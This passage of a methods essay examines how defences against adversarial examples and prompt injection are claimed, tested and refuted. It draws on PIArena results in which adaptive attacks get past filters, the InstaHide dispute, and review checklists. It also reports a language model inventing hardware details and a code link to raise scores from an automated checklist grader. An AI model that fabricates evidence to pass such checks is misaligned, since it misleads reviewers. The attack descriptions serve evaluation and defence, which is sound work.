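That paper is hard to reconcile with Carlini's first step. Like *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, it used compressive sensing, a set of methods for reconstructing a signal from limited measurements. NeurIPS accepted *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, which covered only ℓ0 attacks, while ICLR rejected the later paper, which also covered ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Two papers can't establish a pattern, though, and reviewers had seen many more broken defenses by 2020.

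Conferences have since accepted other defenses that assume restricted attackers. USENIX Security accepted Blacklight in 2022, although it covers only black-box attackers who query the model. AI-Guardian, which was also accepted, assumes that attackers don't know its secrets. ICLR accepted *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2024), which is meant only for transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares adversarial examples on publicly available models. Its abstract calls the white-box threat model "religiously assumed" and unrealistic. Carlini's statement that good papers of this kind never get accepted is therefore too strong, at least today. Reviewers may still reject them more often than papers with broader claims.

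Eykholt and colleagues also counted papers on adversarial examples at two leading security conferences in 2023 and found 21 on attacks and 4 on defenses. Without the number of submissions, it's impossible to tell from this ratio whether reviewers are harder on defenses. Researchers may write more attack papers, since an attack only has to succeed once, while a defense has to stop every attempt the threat model permits. ICLR publishes its reviews of rejected papers, so someone could sort its defense submissions by threat model and compare acceptance rates. Eykholt and colleagues, like Carlini, relied on experience and examples instead.

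### Why reviewers ask for strong attackers

If authors could choose any attacker they liked, conferences would accept many defenses that protect against almost nobody. If reviewers had let the random resizing paper exclude the attack it dismissed as computationally impossible, its reported accuracy would have been correct, but the defense would still have been useless against anyone willing to run that attack.

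Athalye and colleagues say a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries. This is less strict than the standard Eykholt and colleagues attribute to them, because the defender may keep the weights secret. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2019 guidance was partly for reviewers, likewise expected testing a spam detector against attackers with no direct access to the model to look very different from testing a self-driving car's vision system for the worst case. A reviewer who rejects every defense that doesn't assume a white-box attacker applies a stricter rule than either paper recommends.

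PubDef falls below Athalye and colleagues' minimum. An earlier version, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), assumes that attackers don't know the weights or the training data, can't train their own model, and can't query the target many times. It justifies these assumptions partly on the grounds that existing protections elsewhere in the system can stop or weaken the excluded attacks. David Wagner co-wrote both PubDef and Athalye and colleagues' 2018 paper, so the minimum isn't fixed even within this small group of researchers.

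Reviewers can evaluate a restriction only if the paper explains it, and a threat model only if the paper states it. PubDef gives a reason for its restriction, so a reviewer can ask whether companies really do limit queries in this way. A NeurIPS reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper, who claimed long experience in security, thought the paper revealed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences accept. This reviewer found "white-box" too vague and wanted to know exactly what each attacker could see and query, which a defense with a narrow claim could specify.

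### After a conference accepts a flawed paper

Even careful reviewers will let some flawed papers through. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) doubt that better reviewing can prevent this. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about a tenfold increase in less than a decade, and ICLR's organizers reported another "large increase in scale" in 2026. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while demonstrating a deep flaw often takes much longer. Carlini's exchanges with the SABRE team, for example, lasted more than two months.

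A journal can correct a paper or force its retraction. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board to remove a flawed paper, no way to attach an erratum, and no power to make authors withdraw their work. The twelve teams who agreed that Tramèr and colleagues had broken their defenses could therefore leave their published papers unchanged.

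Critics can post a comment on ICLR's review site, where few people will see it, or write a blog post that no independent expert has checked. They can also publish in a less prominent venue. In 2019 the online journal Distill published "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a response to the well-known paper "Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, They are Features". Schaeffer and colleagues report that the response has 2% as many citations as the original.

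The original paper was about why adversarial examples exist and didn't propose a defense. A short response would probably be cited less than a famous paper even if every reader of the original knew about the response, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how many people missed the criticism. Other refutations have been very influential. Eykholt and colleagues largely attribute the community's skepticism about new defenses to Athalye and colleagues.

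Refutations can also get into the main program of a conference, as Tramèr and colleagues' did. One reviewer listed the attacks' use of existing techniques as a weakness. Conferences reward novelty, but people relying on a defense should be more worried if a known technique can break it than if breaking it requires a new one. The final recommendation on the paper describes mixed reviews and several rounds of discussion before the reviewers came to support it.

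Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their case rest on anecdotes and personal experience, because evidence about criticism after publication is scarce. Their account of what conferences can and can't do is easier to check. Researchers can defend a flawed paper by pointing to peer review and dismissing an informal critique until people lose interest. They also have no official way to restore their reputation after a mistaken attack on a sound paper, such as the first attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's self-ensemble.

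### InstaHide's prize

In December 2020, a method called InstaHide won a major prize about a month after researchers had published an attack on it. Its Princeton developers wanted to let people train a model on private images without revealing them. InstaHide blends each private image with several others, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. The attacker's goal is to recover the original images rather than fool a classifier.

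In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) objects that the InstaHide paper never defined privacy, so no experiment could refute its privacy claim. The developers did later release a challenge with a definite task, reconstructing the original images from the disguised ones. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) posted *An Attack on InstaHide* on November 10, and Carlini reports that they broke the challenge completely.

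Nokia held the Bell Labs Prize ceremony on December 3, according to Georgia Tech's *Nokia Announces 2020 Bell Labs Prize Winners* (2020). InstaHide took second place and $50,000. Carlini called the award a "grave error" and at first complained that the developers hadn't withdrawn their entry. Two days later, he added an update saying that they had told the committee about the attack and that it had awarded the prize with full knowledge of it.

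Ignorance of the refutation therefore doesn't explain the judges' decision. They may have valued the idea more than its current security, since the competition was for "disruptive innovations". But Carlini recalls that the Bell Labs researcher who presented the award admitted not understanding how InstaHide was secure and added that "it works nonetheless".

The developers replied that they had never meant InstaHide to be "mission-critical encryption" and that the attack was not yet cost-effective in the settings they had in mind. They also argued that the attack wouldn't work if an attacker saw only one disguised version of each image. Carlini answered that renting the computing power for the attack cost less than $20. He also said the developers were moving the goalposts, because their paper had never mentioned a more modest aim.

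Schultz (2020), in *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*, quotes a more general defense from Zhao Song, one of the developers. Song thinks a system should be judged by how quickly someone can break it and what happens then, not simply as broken or unbroken. Defining security by the cost of an attack is legitimate, but such a claim needs to state that cost, preferably before the attack. Schultz mentions hospitals that want to learn from patient data as possible users, and a cost of $20 would be unlikely to deter someone who wanted patient scans.

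Schultz's article, which Princeton published on December 22, warns that InstaHide might not be completely secure against every attack but doesn't mention that someone had already solved the challenge. The developers, Huang, Song and colleagues, list the attack on their *InstaHide Challenge* page, so what a newcomer learns about InstaHide depends on which of the two they find first.

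## Proposed standards for stating and checking claims

The InstaHide paper never defined privacy, so the method's developers and critics could argue about what the paper had claimed. Researchers, conference organizers and a government institute have proposed ways to prevent such disputes or settle them sooner. The proposals include questions that authors must answer, shared tests and new places to publish criticism. No single proposal deals with every fault, because even a thorough test that exposes false claims can't stop a journalist from leaving out the conditions of a true one.

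### The 2019 checklist

The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for testing defenses against adversarial examples. Authors should state a precise threat model, test the complete defense against attacks adapted to it, release their code and trained model, and report the model's accuracy when it is not under attack. They should also keep raising the limit on the attacker's changes until every attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations where that item would have revealed the flaw.

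One practical reason to ask for code is that when Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

Another item prevents a mistake in combining results. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 100 images. One fools the classifier on the first 50 images and the other on the last 50. Each attack leaves accuracy at 50%, so an author who reports the lower of the two results will publish 50%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image, and true robust accuracy is 0%. If f(a(x)) is 1 when the model correctly labels image x under attack a, and 0 otherwise, authors should report

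mean over x of [min over a of f(a(x))],

and not

min over a of [mean over x of f(a(x))].

The first quantity is never larger than the second, and it matches the word "every" in a robustness claim.

Most of the checklist helps to catch claims that are false even under the paper's own threat model. A few items concern whether that threat model matters in practice. Under these items, authors who cite security as their motive should model a realistic attacker and justify any limit on how much the attacker can change the input, and authors who propose a general defense should also test it on rotations and ordinary image corruption. The checklist does little about careless readers, except that they can compare a headline with the threat model if the paper states one.

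Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known in 2019, did not satisfy all of them, and a defense could satisfy every item and still be useless. Carlini and colleagues expected authors to make different mistakes in future and planned to update the list.

Nobody has measured the checklist's effect. Defenses kept failing after 2019, as the 2020 re-test by Tramèr and colleagues showed, but that doesn't prove the checks are useless. One item is to verify that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the attacker may make large changes. SABRE's published results failed that check five years after the checklist appeared, so its authors and reviewers either didn't apply the check or didn't act on the result.

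### An answer that missed the question

Authors can also go through the checklist without giving their answers. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (2020), Jiang, Chen and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training in which a second neural network learns to produce the altered images. They wrote in an appendix that their evaluation was trustworthy because they had verified all the items listed by Carlini and colleagues.

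The paper's response to "State a precise threat model" is that the defense has no detector, masked gradients or denoiser, and that the model was unaware of the attack mechanism. This response mostly lists techniques the defense does not use, and it omits what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The appendix has no entry for releasing code and trained models, an omission that Carlini and colleagues class as a severe flaw. According to a note on the first page, the code will be released once a venue accepts the paper.

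A patient reader can find much of the threat model elsewhere in the paper. Jiang and colleagues write in their second section that they focus on ℓ∞ attacks, and they label their experiments as white-box or black-box. The poor answer also isn't evidence that the defense fails. They tried an attack designed for their own model and checked that attacks eventually succeed every time as the limit on perturbation size grows.

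The paper's tables let readers check more than the appendix does. For one version of the defense on CIFAR-10, the strongest white-box attack reduced accuracy to 43%, while transfer attacks left it at 70% or more. White-box attacks should reduce accuracy more than transfer attacks, as they do here but not in the thermometer encoding paper. However, some of the transfer attacks left accuracy at about 88%, which is higher than the 85% reported for that version without any attack, so they add almost nothing to the evidence.

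The best argument for checklists is that they make faults visible, and this case supports it. A reviewer who looks under "threat model" and finds no attacker can see the problem in seconds. Without the heading, the reviewer would have to read the whole paper to notice what was missing. But the fault will be corrected only if someone reads the answer and has the authority to ask for a better one.

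### Shared tests for image classifiers

A shared benchmark leaves authors fewer choices to get wrong. RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, fixes the dataset, the distance measure and ε, and tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Each entry is therefore close to a complete claim. Readers can see which model the figure describes and what the attacker was allowed to change, and they can compare entries.

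The weakness of this approach is that the standard attacks aren't tailored to the defense being tested. For example, AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's self-ensemble. RobustBench partly allows for this by also listing lower robustness figures from other researchers.

Fixing ε also doesn't show that real attackers will stay within that limit. A popular leaderboard may encourage researchers to keep working on the same limit because their results are then easy to compare.

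### A common platform for prompt injection

Prompt-injection defenses are harder to compare because their developers have tested them on different tasks with different attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that can test any supported defense against the same attacks on the same data. For each defense, the paper reports both how well the model still does the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's instead.

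The evaluation covered eight defenses on 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarizing documents and completing code. By default, the model under attack was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The table gives averages for a static attack and an adaptive attack that could respond to the defense.

| Defense | Task performance without attack | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
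|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| AttentionTracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |

The adaptive attacker could make several attempts at each case, which explains part of the difference between the last two columns. Even so, the static column would be a poor guide for choosing a defense, because PISanitizer looks better than SecAlign++ there but much worse against the adaptive attacker. AttentionTracker stopped almost every attack, but it blocked so many harmless documents that the model became nearly useless.

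The choice of data matters just as much. When Geng and colleagues ran PromptGuard on two older benchmarks, it stopped every attack, so a paper that used only those benchmarks could have reported a perfect score.

Attack success also varies widely between sets of tasks, which an average doesn't show. Adaptive attacks on SecAlign++ succeeded 2% of the time on one set and 44% on another. An attacker who can choose the task will pick the second, so a company should look at the results for the tasks closest to its own use.

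Geng and colleagues also tested false information that contains no obvious instruction. It misled the undefended model in 81% of cases. The rate was still 81% with PIGuard and was 67% with PISanitizer. Developers should therefore state whether their definition of prompt injection includes documents that contain false information but no instructions.

PIArena can expose false claims and makes it harder to get good results by choosing convenient data. It also improves on tests in which the attacker only tries to make the model print a harmless phrase, because its attackers try to insert phishing links, advertisements or false error messages. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may still not fully reflect real use. They also apply one general adaptive attack to every defense, so an attacker who studied a single defense closely might do better.

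A shared table also lets readers correct the prose around it. In their discussion, Geng and colleagues give DataFilter's attack success rates as 52% with the static attack and 51% with a simpler one, but their table shows 22% and 37%. The discussion's numbers are the task-performance figures from the neighboring column.

### Asking authors about their own wording

An abstract can claim more than the tests showed, even when the tests are good. NeurIPS addresses this in a checklist that authors submit with their papers. The first of its 15 questions in 2024 was whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer.

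*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints the checklist's instructions. Under these instructions, claims should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalize. Authors may mention a larger goal if they make clear they have not reached it. A second question covers limitations, and authors who used only a few datasets should consider what that means for their claims.

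If the defensive distillation paper had gone through the NeurIPS checklist, the first question would have required its authors to consider what their abstract left out, but they could still have answered yes in good faith. The checklist applies to every kind of machine-learning paper, so it doesn't require authors to describe an attacker, and authors are the first to judge their own wording.

The incentives are also mixed. NeurIPS warned authors that reviewers would view a "no" on the claims question unfavorably, but promised that reviewers would not penalize honesty about limitations. NeurIPS's 2026 *paper information checklist* keeps the question about claims. For one 2026 track, NeurIPS told reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection and that they should generally reward openness about limitations.

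Goldberg and colleagues tested whether a language model could help authors complete the checklist. Before the 2024 deadline, volunteers submitted 184 papers, some more than once, for a total of 234 submissions. GPT-4 compared each checklist answer with the paper and suggested improvements in comments that only the authors saw.

About 70% of the 63 people who completed the later survey found the tool useful, and a similar share planned to change their paper or their answers. Of 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. The tool recommended improvements to at least 8 of the 15 answers for every author, and to 12 or more for over half of them. Such frequent criticism can't have helped authors much to identify which of their claims were really too broad.

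The planned changes were mostly small. Thirty-five responses described specific changes, most commonly writing a better justification on the checklist itself. At most two authors mentioned improving the abstract or introduction, where overbroad claims do the most harm. When authors submitted a paper twice and rewrote a justification, the new justification was more than twice as long over half the time, but a longer justification doesn't narrow the paper's claims.

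Goldberg and colleagues studied a checklist question about overclaiming, but one sentence in their own conclusion goes beyond their data. It states that authors who used the tool were "more likely to make substantive revisions", though the experiment had no comparison group of authors who worked without it. They do acknowledge that they can't attribute the changes to the tool.

They also tested whether authors could cheat. A second language model rewrote the justifications without changing the papers, and average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. For example, the model invented a description of the computer hardware and a web address for the code, and the tool accepted both. If a conference used such a tool to screen papers, authors could pass without fixing their papers.

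### Saying what a paper is for

In a 2026 ICML paper on language models, Rando and colleagues propose that authors say whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that others judge the work accordingly. Carlini and colleagues made a similar point in 2019. They listed three reasons to test robustness (stopping an attacker, finding a system's worst-case behavior and measuring progress toward human ability) and argued that the reason should shape the test.

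A reviewer of a security paper would then ask who carries out such attacks and what damage they do, while a reviewer of a formal paper would ask whether the problem is precise enough for others to measure progress on it. Criminals do not limit themselves to changing pixels by at most 8/255, but this would not count against a formal paper, because its authors would not have claimed to stop them.

This proposal mainly addresses claims that are made under conditions that don't matter in practice. Under it, authors could no longer use the example of a self-driving car to justify a defense and then test the defense only against attacks that no one would have reason to carry out. It could also help readers, since a company that saw "we study a formal problem" in an abstract would know not to treat the result as a product test.

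Authors could abuse the distinction by calling their work scientific to avoid questions about real attackers, while still promising security in the title. Reviewers would have to check the title and introduction against the stated purpose. Many papers serve both purposes, and their authors would need to say which results support which. Rando and colleagues argue for the idea but do not test it, so its effect is unknown.

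### A place to publish refutations

Some false claims will get through any checklist. In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could challenge published work and reviewers would assess the challenges.

Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim, and how influential the criticized paper is. The original authors could respond. The conference would also link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes so that readers of either could find the other, which would have helped newcomers to InstaHide.

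Schaeffer and colleagues chose "refutations" over "reproducibility" for the name of their proposed track because a reproducible result can still mislead. They cite papers that predicted a rapid decline in AI models trained on the output of earlier models. The prediction held when researchers trained each new model only on output from the one before it, but critics found little or no decline under the more realistic assumption that training also includes real data. The track could therefore cover both false results and results that depend on unrealistic assumptions.

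They consider the objection that conferences already accept important refutations, and reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism. They also concede that a track could attract petty or hostile submissions and that a refutation can itself be wrong, citing the first attack on the self-ensemble. They write that the attackers discovered their own error, but Fort found it. Fort's discovery strengthens their case for involving the original authors, since Fort might have caught the bug before the result became public.

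No major machine-learning conference appears to have adopted the track by early December 2026. The closest equivalent is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, created with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC). In the *MLRC 2026* announcement on NeurIPS's site, the organizers say this is the first time in the challenge's history that a major machine-learning conference has had a dedicated place for such work. They accepted 16 papers for presentation at the conference, which runs from December 6 to 13 in Sydney.

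NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites papers that confirm earlier results, fail to reproduce them or test how widely they apply. Each paper must first be accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The original study must have appeared in a leading machine-learning venue since 2025. A re-test of a new defense from NeurIPS could qualify, but Carlini's break of SABRE could not, since SABRE appeared at a security conference in 2024. The call also doesn't provide for attaching a critique to the original paper, although this was one of the main reasons for proposing a separate track.

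### Requirements for deployed safeguards

Academic standards don't bind a company that announces a safeguard on its own website. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) for developers of the most capable models. The principles cover safeguards against misuse, such as filters that stop a user from getting help with a cyberattack.

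The institute recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that keep certain people from using the system at all and those that maintain protection over time.
3. Collect evidence, such as attempts by skilled testers to get past the safeguards, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
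4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The first step requires a developer to identify the danger before choosing a test, which helps to avoid claims that are true but concern attackers who don't matter. The outside evidence can expose false claims. Many readers take a result from one date as a description of the product a year later, and regular reassessment addresses this mistake.

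The institute's example shows why the optional details are necessary. It turns a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that safeguards prevent them from being able to. This requirement covers every user and allows no failures, so no finite set of tests could establish that it is met. A developer could make it testable by limiting it to "people without security training" and adding a maximum success rate for attacks. But the institute only calls it "valuable" to name the attackers and assumptions, and its summary of the steps sets no threshold.

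The principles are voluntary. The institute suggests publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary, and accepts that developers may withhold some details from some of the parties involved. It describes the underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, as a step-by-step plan. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* later added a worked example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The institute's summaries include no comparison between developers who followed the steps and developers who did not, so the argument for the principles depends on their logic.

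### Rewriting "our defense stops prompt injection"

The invented claim "our defense stops prompt injection" shows how the proposals fit together. It doesn't specify an attacker, system, data or result. To fill these in from a real case, suppose the defense is PISanitizer, which cleans up documents before a model reads them, and the evidence comes from PIArena. Geng also led the work on PISanitizer, so the weak result under adaptive attack is evidence against the team's own defense.

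All the facts in the middle column come from Geng and colleagues. The last column names the people who ask for that kind of information.

| Part | Added information | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| System | PISanitizer with default settings, protecting Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Rando and colleagues, who warn that readers often can't tell which version a result describes |
| Attacker's goal | Insert phishing links, advertisements or false error messages | Carlini and colleagues |
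| Attacker's knowledge and abilities | Can add text anywhere in a document, query the defended system and revise the text, but does not need the model's weights | Carlini and colleagues |
| Data | 13 sets of text tasks | NeurIPS, in the limitations question reprinted by Goldberg and colleagues |
| Result | Static attack: down from 72% to 4%. Adaptive attack: down from 99% to 86% | Carlini and colleagues, who require adaptive attacks |
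| Cost | Task performance without an attack stays at 74% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Known gap | False information without an obvious instruction still misled the model in 67% of cases on one dataset | NeurIPS, in the same limitations question |
| Date | Tested by 2026, and later attacks may do better | AI Security Institute, which recommends regular reassessment |

The complete claim then reads:

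> In tests published in 2026, PISanitizer with default settings protected the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 13 sets of text tasks. Attackers could add text anywhere in the documents the model read, and tried to make the model pass on phishing links, advertisements or false error messages. A static attack succeeded in 4% of cases with the defense and 72% without it. An attacker who could query the defended system and revise the text succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 99% without the defense. When there was no attack, average task performance was 74% both with and without the defense. On one dataset, false information with no obvious instruction still misled the model in 67% of cases. Later attacks may succeed more often.

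"Protected" in the first sentence would be too strong on its own, but the figures that follow correct it. To guard against selective quotation, an author could write "was tested with" instead.

No news report would print all of this. NeurIPS now asks authors of accepted papers for a short summary for non-specialists, which gives them a chance to write the short version themselves. It has to keep the adaptive result, because without it the reader would get the opposite impression of how the defense copes with a determined attacker. It can leave out the percentages, which are easy to misread. The 86%, for example, is the share of cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded, so "86% of attempts got through" would be wrong. One sentence that would remain true is:

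In a 2026 test on one small AI model, a filter called PISanitizer stopped most ready-made prompt injections, but attackers who could keep revising their injections usually got past it.
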